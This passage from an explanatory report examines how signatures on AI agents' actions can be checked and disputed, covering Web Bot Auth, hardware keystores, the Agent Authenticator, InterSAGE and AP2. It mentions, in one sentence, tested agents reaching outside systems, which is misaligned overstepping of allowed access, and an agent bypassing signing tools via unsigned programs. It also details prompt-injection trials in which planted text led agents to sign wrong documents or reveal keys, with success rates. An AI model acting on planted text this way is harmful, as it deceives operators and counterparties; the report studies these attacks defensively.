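Google is more cautious. It published instructions for checking its signatures on 4 May 2026, according to its *Changelog*. But Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that only some requests from its agent, Google-Agent, are signed, and advises websites to keep checking network addresses as well.

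Amazon both signs agents' requests and checks signatures. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) announced signing in October 2025 for the browser AWS rents to customers. Customers have to switch signing on, as AWS's *Reducing CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth* explains. The next month AWS (2025) announced that its website firewall would let verified agents through by default, at first only on sites that use its CloudFront network. Cloudflare also signs requests from Browser Run, a browser service it rents to customers.

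Signers and checkers don't all follow the same version of the draft. The September draft requires the provider's address in a new format with a label in front. According to Cloudflare's guide, its checks accept only the older format and fail on the new one. OpenAI's instructions show the older format and Google's show the newer one. If the guide is right, Google's signatures fail Cloudflare's checks, though Cloudflare may make an exception or have updated its software before its guide. An honest agent whose signature failed this way would look like any other unidentified visitor.

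### Proving it months later

A website needs to check a signature only once, when the request arrives, but a dispute may begin months later. By then the provider may have replaced the key and removed the old one from its directory. The supplier needs the original request, a copy of the public key and some way to show that the provider published it.

The encrypted connection to the directory lets the supplier confirm that the key came from the provider's website. But the supplier can't use the connection to prove this to a judge. Both ends share the keys that protect the data, so the supplier could have invented the exchange, as Denning warned of shared keys. Meunier and Major recommend that providers also sign the directory, but with the keys listed in it, so a forger could list their own key in a false directory and sign it with that key. Copies that independent companies fetched at the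 time would be more convincing, especially if they were time-stamped.

Many suppliers will not have the signature. If a company such as Akamai or Amazon checks it for them, they may keep only the result. The AWS firewall, for example, labels a request as verified, invalid, expired or from an unknown bot. A "verified" label in a log shows only that Amazon reported a successful check, and nobody can repeat the check from the log alone.

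The draft also has no way to revoke a key, so a provider whose key is stolen can only remove it from the directory and wait for websites to refresh their copies. The draft's sample directory lets websites keep a copy for a day, so a thief could keep producing valid signatures for up to a day after the removal. If the directory is temporarily unreachable, websites should keep using their old copies, because otherwise an outage would cancel the provider's keys everywhere at once. However, this may let a stolen key stay usable for longer.

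### Actions without a signature

Signing is voluntary, and most web requests have no signature. Meunier and Major point out that a website can't infer anything about the sender from a missing signature. The sender may be a person, an agent whose provider doesn't sign, or an agent avoiding identification. Loosemore (2026) adds in *Know Your Agent* that some agents work inside the customer's own browser, where a service may see only an ordinary logged-in customer.

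A missing signature is even less informative when a provider signs only some of its agent's requests. Suppose Google signed 40% of its agent's requests (an invented figure). The other 60% would arrive unsigned, as would nearly all requests from ordinary visitors. A missing signature would then reduce the odds that a request came from Google's agent rather than an ordinary visitor by only about 40%.

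A provider that signs everything its browser sends can still leave some of its agents' actions unsigned. In AgentCore, the browser tool adds the signatures. If an agent can also start a program that connects to the internet directly, that program's requests go out unsigned. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents they were testing had reached outside systems. The owner of such a system can't rely on finding the developer's signature in its logs, because Web Bot Auth doesn't force an agent to send its requests through the tool that signs them.

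Websites could refuse unsigned requests, and the protocol includes a way to ask for a signature. But people's browsers don't normally sign requests, so a shop that required signatures would turn away its human customers. Loosemore recommends safeguards that apply whether a person or an agent is clicking, such as spending caps, a fresh confirmation before an important action, and a way to undo it. These reduce the harm from an unsigned order without identifying who placed it.

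### Answers for a key the provider holds

The provider and any of its staff with access to the signing system can use the key. Customers can use it indirectly by instructing the agent, and outsiders can do so by planting text for the agent to read. Malware on a customer's computer can't copy the key, but it may still steal the customer's login and use it to have the agent make purchases.

The signature must cover the website's address, the provider's address and the period of validity. It covers the order only if the provider chooses to include a hash of the request body. An agent may also sign an extra header stating its intent, but that header would record what the software reported rather than what a person wanted.

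The provider could produce a false record, and so could someone who took over its website and published a new key there. The supplier could alter anything the signature doesn't cover. A website could also attribute a request to the wrong provider through careless checking. Meunier and Major warn that it must look up the address and the key together, because if it looks up the key alone, it may accept one provider's key as another's. The wrongly named provider would have no way to notice, since the website never consults its directory.

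The company can still say that another of the provider's customers placed the order, or that planted text misled the agent. The provider can reply that it only carried out a customer's instructions. Its records may show which account gave the instructions, but the provider controls those records and may have to pay if they show its service was at fault.

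## An experiment with signing keys locked in hardware

An operator can also keep a signing key away from an agent by putting the key in a hardware keystore, without giving it to an outside provider. A hardware keystore is a device that creates keys and signs with them internally, such as a smart card, a security chip inside a computer (a TPM), or a separate machine in a data centre (a hardware security module, or HSM). In August 2026 Sambrook and Sovio, who work at a Huawei security laboratory in Helsinki, published tests of agents that sign through one. They found that the keystore alone does nothing to stop a misled agent from signing the wrong document, so they built further checks around it.

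### What the device protects

To get a signature, a program sends the device some data and a handle, a number that stands for the key. The device computes the signature and sends it back. According to *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing* (Sambrook, 2026), the agent can ask for a signature but cannot read, copy or export the key. Malware like the program that copied an OpenClaw user's files would find no key file to take.

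The prototype uses PKCS #11, a standard interface to such devices. In OASIS's *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 3.2* (2025), an "unextractable" key can never leave the device, even in encrypted form. But once a user has logged in, the interface doesn't restrict which of the device's operations they may perform. According to the guide, a rogue program on the computer may also change commands on their way to the device. Similarly, an attacker who takes over an app on an Android phone might be able to use its keys but can't extract them, according to Android Developers' *Android Keystore system*.

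Attackers exploited this limitation at Adobe in 2012. They broke into a build server, a machine that assembles software for release, and used it to request signatures on malicious programs. In *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th*, Esler (2012) quotes Adobe's statement that the attackers never extracted the private key from the HSM. Their requests reached the signing service through the same protocol as requests for genuine Adobe software.

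Anyone who checked those signatures would have concluded that the malicious programs came from Adobe. Adobe responded by revoking the certificate for all software signed with it after 10 July, according to US-CERT's *Adobe Releases Security Bulletin About Code Signing Certificate* (2012). Adobe also had to issue a new certificate for its genuine products.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case, at a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, had permission to write usage statistics in its own directory. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put debugging output, and one gave the name of the billing file. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the records.

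The user had no right to change the billing file, and the compiler could not indicate whose permission it was using. An agent with access to a keystore is in a similar position. The operator lets it request signatures, but strangers write some of the text it reads. Sambrook and Sovio point out that any request arriving through a valid session succeeds, whether it reflects the operator's wishes or planted text.

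Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it, so a user can't pass on permission they don't have. Language models are harder to fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls them "inherently confusable" because they process instructions and data as one stream of text. He recommends limiting what the system can do with safeguards that don't rely on a language model. The most important check in the Huawei design is such a safeguard, and it resembles a capability because it gives permission to sign one exact document.

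### Five layers and two code changes

Sambrook and Sovio explain their design with two tasks for a coding agent. Both end in a signed commit, a recorded change to a project's code. In the first task, the operator has already reviewed a patch and asks the agent only to apply and commit it. In the second, the operator asks the agent to find a bug, fix it and commit the fix, whose content nobody can know in advance.

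1. The operator registers the agent and the keystore with each other, along with a list of the tools the agent may use. An unregistered program can't open a session. This works the same way for both tasks.

2. Each conversation gets a short-lived session. An encrypted token records the agent's identity, its permitted actions, the number of signatures it may request and the user's exact words. The software fixes those words before the agent reads any outside material, so planted text can't rewrite the request. In the experiments, a session lasted 300 seconds and allowed 15 signatures.

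3. Fixed rules check each request. For the reviewed patch, the operator has already registered its hash, and the software rejects anything with a different hash in under a millisecond. The agent can't register or replace a hash, because the command for doing so is not among its tools. For the fix that the agent writes itself, there is no hash to compare.

4. A second language model compares the user's words with the details of the request, such as the file name and size. It can approve the request, block it or send it to a person. If the operator registered no hash, a person must approve the request even when the model has done so. The same applies once the agent has fetched a web page, even if the hash matches.

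5. The device signs and returns only the signature.

The AI judge in the fourth layer could be fooled, so the guarantee rests on the registered hash or on a person.

The hash check depends on the operator committing to the content before the agent reads anything that might mislead it. The software then compares the result with that commitment, whatever reasons the agent gives. Sambrook and Sovio suggest doing the same for payments by fixing the amount and recipient before an agent reads an invoice. A toner order fixed at $480 could not then become one for $4,800.

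The guarantee is therefore strongest when the agent has the least to decide, as when the operator can supply the hash of a finished patch and the agent only has to file it. For open-ended work, the design reduces to a hardware key and a person who approves every signature, which an operator could have without most of the layers. The operator could instead have the agent write the fix in one session and sign it in another, but a person would still have to review the code in between, and the hash wouldn't protect against any flaw the reviewer missed.

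### The prompt-injection trials

The main experiment used AgentDojo, an open-source framework for testing whether planted text can take over an agent. Sambrook and Sovio used its standard attack wording but wrote their own scenarios about signing documents. The agent had one of three ordinary tasks that involved signing a contract. Each attack had one of four goals. Two were to get a different document signed, one was to get another document signed before the real task, and one was to make the agent reveal a private key.

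The experiment paired each of three tasks with each of four goals, making 12 scenarios. Each of three models ran every scenario four times without the protections and four times with them, for 144 trials in each condition. All the models had instructions to follow every request, so the results don't estimate how often a normally configured agent would fail.

Without the protections, the attacks succeeded in 26 of the 144 trials, or 18.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.6% to 25.1%. Not all of these produced an unwanted signature. For the key-theft goal, the unprotected agent had no keystore at all, only a folder with the private key in a plain file. In the other 108 trials it used the keystore with the surrounding checks switched off. The breakdown below follows from the published totals:

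| Model | Signed a different document | Signed another document first | Revealed the key | All successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 of 24 | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 7 of 48 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11 of 24 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 11 of 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1 of 24 | 1 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 8 of 48 |
| Total | 16 of 72 | 2 of 36 | 8 of 36 | 26 of 144 |

The rate of unwanted signatures was therefore 18 of 108, or 16.7%. The same method gives an interval of about 11% to 25%. Qwen signed the wrong document far more often than DeepSeek but never revealed the key. A fourth model, Minimax-M27, followed the planted text in only 1 of 48 trials. Sambrook and Sovio left it out of the total because the protections had so few attacks to stop.

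With all five layers of protection on and the correct hash registered beforehand, none of the 144 attacks succeeded. Every legitimate task that the models attempted succeeded, but the reported 20 out of 20 combines runs with and without the protections. Only 10 runs had the protections on, which is too few to rule out even a fairly high rate of wrongly blocked requests.

### Misleading tool descriptions

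Someone who controls a server that supplies an agent's tool descriptions can also plant text in them. Sambrook and Sovio tested this separately with MCPTox, a published collection of such attacks. The original attacks succeeded in 37% to 48% of trials, depending on the model. When the researchers adapted them to document signing, the success rate fell to between 3% and 9%.

The researchers then wrote three misleading descriptions specifically for the signing tools. Without protections, these attacks succeeded in 9 of 9 trials with gpt-oss, 8 of 9 with DeepSeek and none with Qwen. With a registered hash, they failed in all 27 trials. The hash check works the same way whether the planted text is in a document or a tool description, because it examines only what the agent submits for signing.

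In another test the operator had registered no hash, so every signature needed a person's approval. The attack success rate, which without protection was 87% for gpt-oss and 100% for DeepSeek, fell to zero. But no person took part, so the requests timed out and the software treated them as refused. In the corresponding test of honest work, the software approved requests automatically. These results show that the software waits for an answer, but not whether a person would give the right one.

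The theft of $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 is a reason for doubt. People at Bybit approved the transaction with keys held in hardware wallets. According to Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), malware had altered the signing interface, and the wallets didn't display everything the transaction would do. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, puts more of the blame on the signers for approving without checking the full details on the device. On either account, the thieves obtained valid signatures despite the hardware keys and human approval.

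Roe's proposal for a display inside the signing device would help with altered screens if the display showed enough for a person to judge the request. It would not help with fatigue. The prototype doesn't limit how many requests it sends to the operator, and an operator who has to approve dozens a day may stop reading them.

### What zero successes can show

If the 144 protected trials were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below 2.6% with 95% confidence. But each scenario ran four times on the same model, at a setting meant to make its answers repeatable. If the four runs always agreed, there would be only 36 separate results, and the upper limit would rise to 9.6%. The key-theft trials also add little evidence, since the protected agent had no key file to reveal.

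The hash check may have been tested even less. Without the protections, the models signed an unwanted document in only 18 of the 108 relevant trials. If they behaved similarly with the protections on, the check received about 18 wrong documents and rejected them all. Eighteen rejections alone would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 18%.

If the hash check is coded correctly, it rejects a different document every time, so the case for it doesn't depend on the number of trials. The check uses SHA-256, and nobody has published a way to make two documents with the same SHA-256 hash. The trials can expose a badly written or misconfigured check but would probably miss a rare bug. More trials would be cheap, since all the experiments together cost $3.79 in model fees.

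The unprotected rate could be much higher against a determined attacker. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AgentDojo to test a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that attacks designed for that model succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best standard attack. Repeating each of five attacks 25 times also raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models produced at least one success against every model.

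The hash check would reject the wrong document even if the model followed every planted instruction, so better attacks would not weaken it. They would matter more where the operator can't register a hash, because more bad requests would reach a person.

### Speed and untested conditions

The attack trials ran on a software emulator of a keystore, so they tested the checks around the device and not the device itself. Sambrook and Sovio also ran their software on a physical TPM, where it passed the same functional tests but was much slower. Once the system had warmed up, a single signature with a registered hash took about 10 milliseconds on the emulator and 350 on the TPM. The AI judge added roughly a second. The delays grew when 20 agents shared one keystore:

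| Arrangement | Average delay, one agent | Average delay, 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Emulator, without the AI judge | 0.05 seconds | 0.17 seconds |
| Emulator, with the AI judge | 0.6 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Physical TPM, without the AI judge | 1.3 seconds | 31 seconds |

With 20 agents on the TPM, 67 of 100 requests failed because the sessions expired or ran out of permitted signatures before the chip could finish. Sambrook and Sovio intend the system for occasional, important signatures, such as those on code and certified documents. An agent that signs every web request would need something faster.

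They also assume that the operating system is sound and that nobody attacks the device physically. The first four layers are ordinary software on the host computer, so an attacker who controls the operating system might get signatures without passing any of the checks, although the key would stay in the device.

### What the supplier learns

All 18 unwanted signatures in the unprotected trials came from the right key, so each would have passed an ordinary check.

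If the key that signed the disputed toner order was locked in hardware, a thief is much less likely to have copied it. In the invented figures used earlier, a copied key had a 10% chance of being the explanation after the signature check. If the hardware ruled this out completely, the chance that the company wanted the order would rise from 60% to 67%, and the chance that planted text misled the agent would rise from 16% to 18%. The odds between those two explanations would stay the same.

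A registered hash could change those odds. If the supplier knew that someone at the company had fixed the exact order before the agent started work, it could nearly rule out planted text on a web page as the cause. But the device signs only the document, not a record of the checks, so the supplier would see the same kind of signature whether the company had registered the hash, approved the request in a hurry or switched the checks off.

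The prototype records its decisions in a log with no protection against tampering. Sambrook and Sovio recommend that real deployments sign the entries or link them by hashes, so that later changes can be detected. The operator would still decide what goes into the log, but if a person signed the commitment, as in a mandate, the supplier could check that signature independently.

### Answers for a key locked in hardware

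Both the agent and the operator can use the key through a valid session. Malware with enough control of the computer can request signatures too. Ordinary Git and login tools can reach the device directly, bypassing the first four layers. Sambrook and Sovio therefore require separate keys for people and agents, and would keep the direct connection off any machine the agent can reach.

The signature covers the document that the agent submits, but not the user's request, the registered hash or any human approval. For a code change, the prototype signs the commit message and a snapshot of the files, but not the time or the change's place in the project's history. Git can't yet verify these signatures because it expects a signature over the complete commit record.

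The operator could produce a false record by having the device sign anything and editing the log to match. An outsider who took over the computer could do the same, but only while the access lasted. The outsider could still put a false date in a document, since the prototype's signatures carry no independent time stamp.

The company can no longer easily claim that somebody copied the key. It can still claim that malware requested the signature or that planted text misled the agent. A registered hash would weaken the second claim, but the company keeps the record of it, so the hash helps the supplier only if the supplier received trustworthy evidence of the registration before the dispute began.

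## Agent Authenticator and InterSAGE: the runtime signs for the agent

A hardware keystore signs whatever arrives through a valid session, and its signature doesn't show what was checked beforehand. The Agent Authenticator, a design Ganesan published in November 2026, puts a program between the agent and the hardware. This program enforces limits that a person has signed, and its signatures cover those limits and any human approval. The toner supplier could then check for itself whether an order was within the limits. Ganesan has not built a full version, so the case for the design rests on argument rather than tests.

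### Why the runtime names the destination

The design is based on passkeys, which replace passwords with a separate key pair for each website. A phone or computer stores the secret key, often in protected hardware, and uses it after the owner confirms with a fingerprint or similar check. The browser selects the key by the address it is connected to. If a fraudster lures someone to a fake version of their bank's website, the browser finds no key for that address and cannot sign.

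Agents can't use passkeys directly because each signature needs a human gesture. Ganesan keeps a separate key for each service but has the runtime, instead of the browser, read the service's address from the live encrypted connection. The model can request an action but cannot choose the address that goes into the signature. If planted text sends a coding agent to a fake package registry, the agent has no key that works there.

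This does not protect the services the agent is supposed to use. Planted text can still lead the agent to publish something harmful on the real registry.

### Four keys and a mandate

The authenticator is a background program that runs with different privileges from the agent. It holds three of the design's four keys, and a person holds the fourth. The model can't read any of them.

| Key | Holder | Purpose | Lifetime |
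|---|---|---|---|
| Approver key | A person, as a passkey | Signs mandates and approves single actions | Long |
| Authenticator identity key | The authenticator | Identifies the authenticator | As long as the device or cloud environment |
| Agent credential key | The authenticator, one per agent and service | Signs the agent's requests to that service | One task in the cloud; on a laptop, until the mandate expires or someone revokes the key |
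| Evidence key | The authenticator | Signs records of what the authenticator allowed or refused | Replaced regularly |

A mandate names the agent's key, the services and actions it permits, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. It also sets a minimum standard for storing the key and states whether the agent may delegate. An agent that may delegate can give another agent only a subset of its own permissions.

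In 2025, text planted in a public GitHub repository led an agent to copy the contents of private repositories into public view. The agent's token covered every repository its user could reach. Ganesan expects, based on the incident report and not a test, that a mandate naming the permitted repositories would have contained the damage.

The authenticator shows the person a plain-language version of the mandate, and the person signs the mandate with an ordinary passkey. The passkey signs a hash of the mandate in place of a website's random challenge, so existing phones work without changes. But a passkey doesn't display the text behind the hash, so the person has to trust other software to show the mandate correctly. The Bybit thieves exploited a similar weakness when they altered the screen the signers relied on.

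### Publishing a package

Suppose a developer's agent maintains a package on a public registry. The mandate lets the agent publish new versions, but the developer must approve each one.

1. The agent asks to publish version 2.4. It has no password or token to send with the request.

2. The runtime connects to the registry and takes the address from the connection. The registry sends a challenge, a random value that it will accept only once.

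3. The authenticator checks that the mandate permits this action at this registry and hasn't expired, and that the key's storage still meets the required standard.

4. Because publishing needs fresh approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the developer's phone. The developer approves it with the passkey, which signs a hash of the exact data that the authenticator is about to sign. This is step-up approval, and nobody can reuse it for another request. Routine actions skip this step.

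5. The authenticator signs the request with the agent's key for this registry and attaches the developer's approval.

6. The registry checks the request against its own copy of the mandate.

7. If the request passes, the registry issues a short-lived access token that works only together with the agent's key. A thief who copies the token alone can't use it.

The data signed in step 5 include the registry's name and address, the challenge, the identifier of the agent's key, a hash of the mandate, the standard of key storage and the action. A counter increases with every signature. Two flags indicate whether the agent is acting within its mandate and whether a person approved this particular action.

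In step 6 the registry first confirms that the key is registered and not revoked. It then checks that the address is its own, the challenge is unused and the signature is valid. If the counter has not gone up, somebody may have cloned the key, so the registry revokes it. Next, the registry checks the mandate's hash and expiry date, whether the mandate permits the action, and whether the key's storage is good enough. Finally, it verifies the developer's approval.

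Some of these checks repeat step 3. If an intruder took over the developer's computer and made the authenticator skip its checks, the registry would still reject a request that exceeded the mandate or lacked the developer's approval.

Ganesan doesn't specify whether the signed action must include a hash of the package file. If the action includes only the name and version number, a misled agent could get approval for version 2.4 and then upload different code. A hash would tie the approval to one file, as in the Huawei design.

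### Assurance levels

Each chip maker has its own format for attestation. To spare services from having to understand them all, the authenticator reports one of four assurance levels. The last column of this table follows from Ganesan's definitions:

| Level | Where the key is kept | Main remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | In software | Programs that can read the file or memory can copy the key |
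| AL1 | In a keystore without hardware isolation, or the service relies only on the cloud platform's identity system | Sufficiently privileged software may copy or misuse the credential |
| AL2 | In dedicated secure hardware | Nobody can copy the key, but other software on the machine may get it to sign |
| AL3 | In a TEE that also isolates the agent's code and measures the runtime | The administrator is kept out only if the TEE itself is sound |

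A registry might require AL2 and human approval for publishing. Laptops typically reach AL2, while AL3 needs a cloud machine with a trusted execution environment (TEE).

At AL2, the hardware can't identify which program requested a signature. The authenticator therefore signs only for processes it launched. It identifies them by tracing which process started which. A malicious package that the agent installs would presumably pass this check, because the agent started it. Ganesan acknowledges that the check is a software control and that an administrator can defeat it.

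### Action records

Each time the authenticator signs or refuses a request, it records the agent, mandate, action, target and outcome. It signs this record with a separate evidence key, which the agent never controls. If one key signed both requests and records, a misled agent might obtain a signature on a false record by presenting it as an ordinary request. The authenticator also replaces the evidence key in a way that prevents anyone who obtains the current key from forging records from earlier periods.

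Each record includes a hash of the one before, so changing a record later breaks the chain. The authenticator sends the latest hash to a service with each signed request, and periodically registers it in an outside transparency log. An operator who rewrote the records would have to explain why the log had a different hash. But Ganesan's list of signed fields doesn't include this hash. Unless the signature covers it, the operator could accuse whoever runs the log of making it up.

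The authenticator observes only actions that need a credential, so it misses others, such as the agent editing a file on the developer's computer. The runtime can report such edits, and the log labels them as runtime-reported because they come from the agent's supporting software. In the package example, the authenticator's record is good evidence that the agent asked to publish version 2.4. The evidence of how harmful code got into the package is weaker because it depends on the runtime's reports.

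The record also describes the authenticator's decision, not the final result. The authenticator writes it before the registry accepts the package, so only the registry can confirm that version 2.4 was published.

An administrator can stop the authenticator. It regularly sends a signed heartbeat message, so stopping it leaves a visible gap, but the gap doesn't show what happened in the meantime.

### What the Agent Authenticator excludes

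Ganesan's security analysis excludes an attacker with administrator privileges on a developer's machine, physical attacks on secure hardware, a compromised company login service, and a person who knowingly approves a harmful action. Excluding administrators matters most in a dispute, because a laptop's owner is often its administrator and may be the person denying the action. Physical attacks also matter in practice, because researchers have used them to forge attestation reports.

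The analysis is informal, though Ganesan plans to check the protocol with formal verification software. Ganesan reports no measurements of speed, ease of use or how well people review approval requests. He expects the design would have blocked the Nx theft because the malware would have found no credentials on the disk. This seems right for services that adopt the design. For other services, the authenticator may have to obtain an ordinary token through an intermediary. It would keep the token away from the model and record the action at AL1 or lower.

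### InterSAGE's claim about its log

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) makes a stronger claim for its records. It proposes a set of protocols that agents from different organisations could use to check each other's identity and authority. Zou, Guo and colleagues call it a positioning paper and leave detailed proofs and performance tests to later publications.

A component called the kernel holds the agent's signing key. The kernel can run on the agent's machine or as a remote service. The agent's code can request signatures but can't read the key. A central registry signs an identity card that states the agent's public key and the limits of what the agent may ever do. The card also ties the agent to its developer, its code, its operator and the setting it runs in.

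For each action, the kernel signs a trace entry containing the action's details, result and time, and a hash of the previous entry. It signs with the agent's identity key, not a separate evidence key. According to Zou and colleagues, if the signature and identity card are both valid, then "the named agent did perform the recorded action". The agent can deny the action only by claiming that someone compromised the kernel.

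By itself, a valid signature shows only that someone able to use the key signed the entry. If the kernel sends a toner order to the supplier and records exactly what it sent, the entry is good evidence that the order went out. But if the agent's software only reports that it ordered toner and the kernel signs that report, a faulty or hijacked agent could produce a false entry even when the kernel works perfectly.

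Zou and colleagues partly recognise this limit. They write that an attacker who takes over the model or its memory can't forge earlier entries, so the log is sound up to the moment of the breach. This guarantee doesn't cover later entries, even if the kernel is still intact.

The claim also depends on the central registry. A dishonest registry could issue a card linking the agent's name to a key the registry controls, then sign entries in that name without touching the kernel. Zou and colleagues assume that the registry is honest and that the kernel never signs without authorization. The conclusion that only a compromised kernel could explain a false entry is reasonable only if those assumptions hold and the kernel observes the actions itself.

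Even a true entry would leave open whether the company wanted the toner or planted text had misled the agent.

### The administrator as a possible forger

InterSAGE addresses whether the agent can deny an action, but a dispute over an invoice would be between the company and the supplier. Under InterSAGE, they would argue about whether the kernel was working properly. The kernel's administrator is best placed to know, but may have a stake in the answer.

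| Who runs the kernel | Possible motive | Problem for the other side |
|---|---|---|
| The company that received the toner | To avoid paying for an order it regrets | The company can claim that someone broke into its kernel, and it controls most of the evidence |
| An outside operator | To earn a commission, or to blame a customer for its own mistake | The operator may be able to create an entry for an order that the agent never placed |
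| A marketplace that provides the agent and sells the toner | To invent a sale | The marketplace controls both the order and the record of it |

How easily an administrator could forge an entry depends on where the kernel stores the key. InterSAGE offers three tiers, from lowest to highest: a file with restricted permissions (for development and testing), the operating system's keychain, and a TEE. Zou and colleagues say that the key never leaves the kernel's protected boundary in any tier. But an administrator can normally read a restricted file, so in the lowest tier they could copy the key and sign entries on another machine. A TEE is meant to prevent this, though the administrator can still influence what the agent reads.

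Zou and colleagues suggest judging a claim of compromise by the storage tier and the attestation records. This helps if the supplier obtained those records when it accepted the order. If the records stayed with the company, the supplier has to rely on evidence from the other side of the dispute.

The hash chain doesn't solve this problem by itself, because an administrator who can use the key can write a new chain from the beginning and sign every entry. Zou and colleagues suggest periodically recording the latest hash with a public time-stamping service or on a distributed ledger, which would expose a later rewrite but not an entry that was false when the kernel signed it.

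An administrator could also misuse the Agent Authenticator, but the approver's passkey limits the damage. If the mandate allows toner orders up to $500, a dishonest administrator might create a false order for $450, but a supplier that checked the mandate would reject one for $4,800. This limit helps only if the administrator can't use the approver's passkey. In a small company, one person may have both the laptop and the passkey.

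If the company runs the kernel, a contract could also require it to pay even when someone compromises the kernel, so the company would gain nothing by claiming a break-in.

### AP2: who signs a purchase

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, uses mandates for shopping. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that also works on passkeys. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

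AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides each purchase between two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. A mandate is "open" while it contains only limits, and "closed" once it refers to one specific purchase. The signatures depend on whether the user is there to approve the final purchase:

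| Document | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and prices in the cart | Merchant | Merchant |
| Open mandates, with the limits | Not needed | User or agent's provider |
| Closed mandates, for the specific purchase | User or agent's provider | Agent |
| Receipt for the goods | Merchant | Merchant |
| Receipt for the payment | Merchant's payment processor | Merchant's payment processor |

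The user sees and approves the mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software with no language model. If the user will be absent, the open mandates include the agent's public key, so only the holder of the matching private key can use them. The merchant checks that the final cart falls within the limits. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, a merchant that can't tell whether it does can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase directly.

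In one sample from the documentation, the mandates are valid for an hour and let an agent buy a single pair of limited-edition gold sneakers from one shop for at most $200. The agent buys them for $199. The user has left the agent almost nothing to decide, so the signed limits are good evidence that the user wanted these shoes.

Another example in the documentation is harder to put into a mandate. A user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. AP2 has standard limits for merchants, items, quantities, amounts and dates, but not for closeness to a stage. Someone could define a new limit or list the acceptable seats in advance. Otherwise the agent decides what counts as close, and a valid signature doesn't show that the user would agree with that decision.

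The agent also drafts the limits the user approves. A misled agent might write a mandate that is too broad, and the user would have to notice this on the trusted surface before signing.

Under AP2's trusted agent provider model, the company that provides the agent asks the user for approval, then signs the mandate with its own key instead of the user's. The sample mandate for the sneakers is signed this way. The provider must prevent the agent from accessing this key, but the merchant still has to trust the provider that the user agreed. If the user denies agreeing, the provider is in much the same position as the administrator of an InterSAGE kernel.

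AP2 doesn't require hardware protection for the agent's key. Its documentation suggests, as one option, having ordinary software check each closed mandate before signing it. A thief who copied both the agent's key and an open mandate could make purchases within the mandate's limits until it expired.

A misled agent might also use one mandate several times. If a mandate allows a $500 purchase from any of three merchants, the agent could spend $500 at each, and no merchant would see the other orders. AP2 forbids this, but it also treats agents as potential attackers, so a rule that agents must follow is weak protection. The payment companies can see the overlapping mandates and may reject them, though AP2 doesn't require this.

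Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, describes AP2's mandates as a durable record of consent. In a dispute, the parties can combine the mandates and receipts to show what the user approved and what the merchant accepted. AP2 leaves others to set the rules for resolving disputes and to decide how long to keep the evidence.

### NIST on agent identity and human approval

NIST supports several of the ideas behind these designs but does not say who should hold an agent's key. Its August 2026 post, *Back to the Future*, argues that each agent needs its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. Sharing a person's credentials with an agent leaves gaps in accountability, and running an agent under a person's local account undermines non-repudiation. Six months earlier, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*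 (2026), a paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), had asked how to manage agents' keys and whether to tie agents' identities to specific hardware, but the August post answers neither question.

NIST reports a common view that running agents in the cloud will be more secure, partly because cloud systems can use trusted hardware. It expects people to keep running agents on their own computers too, and recommends confining those agents within hardened software or a sandbox.

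NIST is wary of relying on human approval. Attackers sometimes send a person so many login prompts that the person eventually accepts one. An agent that asks for approval too often could similarly teach its user to click "allow" without reading, which would undermine the accountability that approval is meant to provide. Ganesan shares this concern and would ask for approval only for actions listed in the mandate.

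In the toner example, the odds before any approval were 60 to 16, or 3.75 to 1, that the company wanted the order and not that planted text had misled the agent. Suppose, using invented percentages, that people approve 98% of the orders they want. If they also approve 10% of misled orders, a valid approval raises the odds to about 37 to 1. If they are tired and approve 90% of misled orders, it raises the odds only to about 4 to 1. The supplier would receive the same valid signature in both cases.

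### Answers for a key the runtime holds

The authenticator or kernel uses the key at the request of the agent or a program the agent has started. An administrator may also be able to use it. Ordinary malware can't copy the key from secure hardware, but it may be able to pass as one of the agent's programs. Outsiders can also use the key indirectly by planting text for the agent to read.

An Agent Authenticator signature covers the service's address, the action, the mandate and any human approval. It doesn't cover what the agent had read, and it may not cover the contents of a file the agent uploads. The signed data also contain no time, so the service would need other evidence to prove when it issued the challenge. InterSAGE's entries include a time, which the kernel supplies.

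The administrator could produce a false record. With the Agent Authenticator, a service that checks the mandate would reject any false request that exceeds the mandate's limits, and the most sensitive actions would also need the approver's passkey. The operator of InterSAGE's central registry could forge an agent's identity, and an AP2 provider that signs for its users could fake their consent.

The company can still say that planted text misled the agent into an action within the mandate, or that an intruder made the runtime sign. If someone approved the action with a passkey, the company would have to argue that the screen was wrong or that the person didn't read it. The claim about an intruder is hardest to test when the company runs the runtime itself, because the supplier must rely on the company's records to learn whether anyone broke in.

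## K-Veritas: an independent service holds the key

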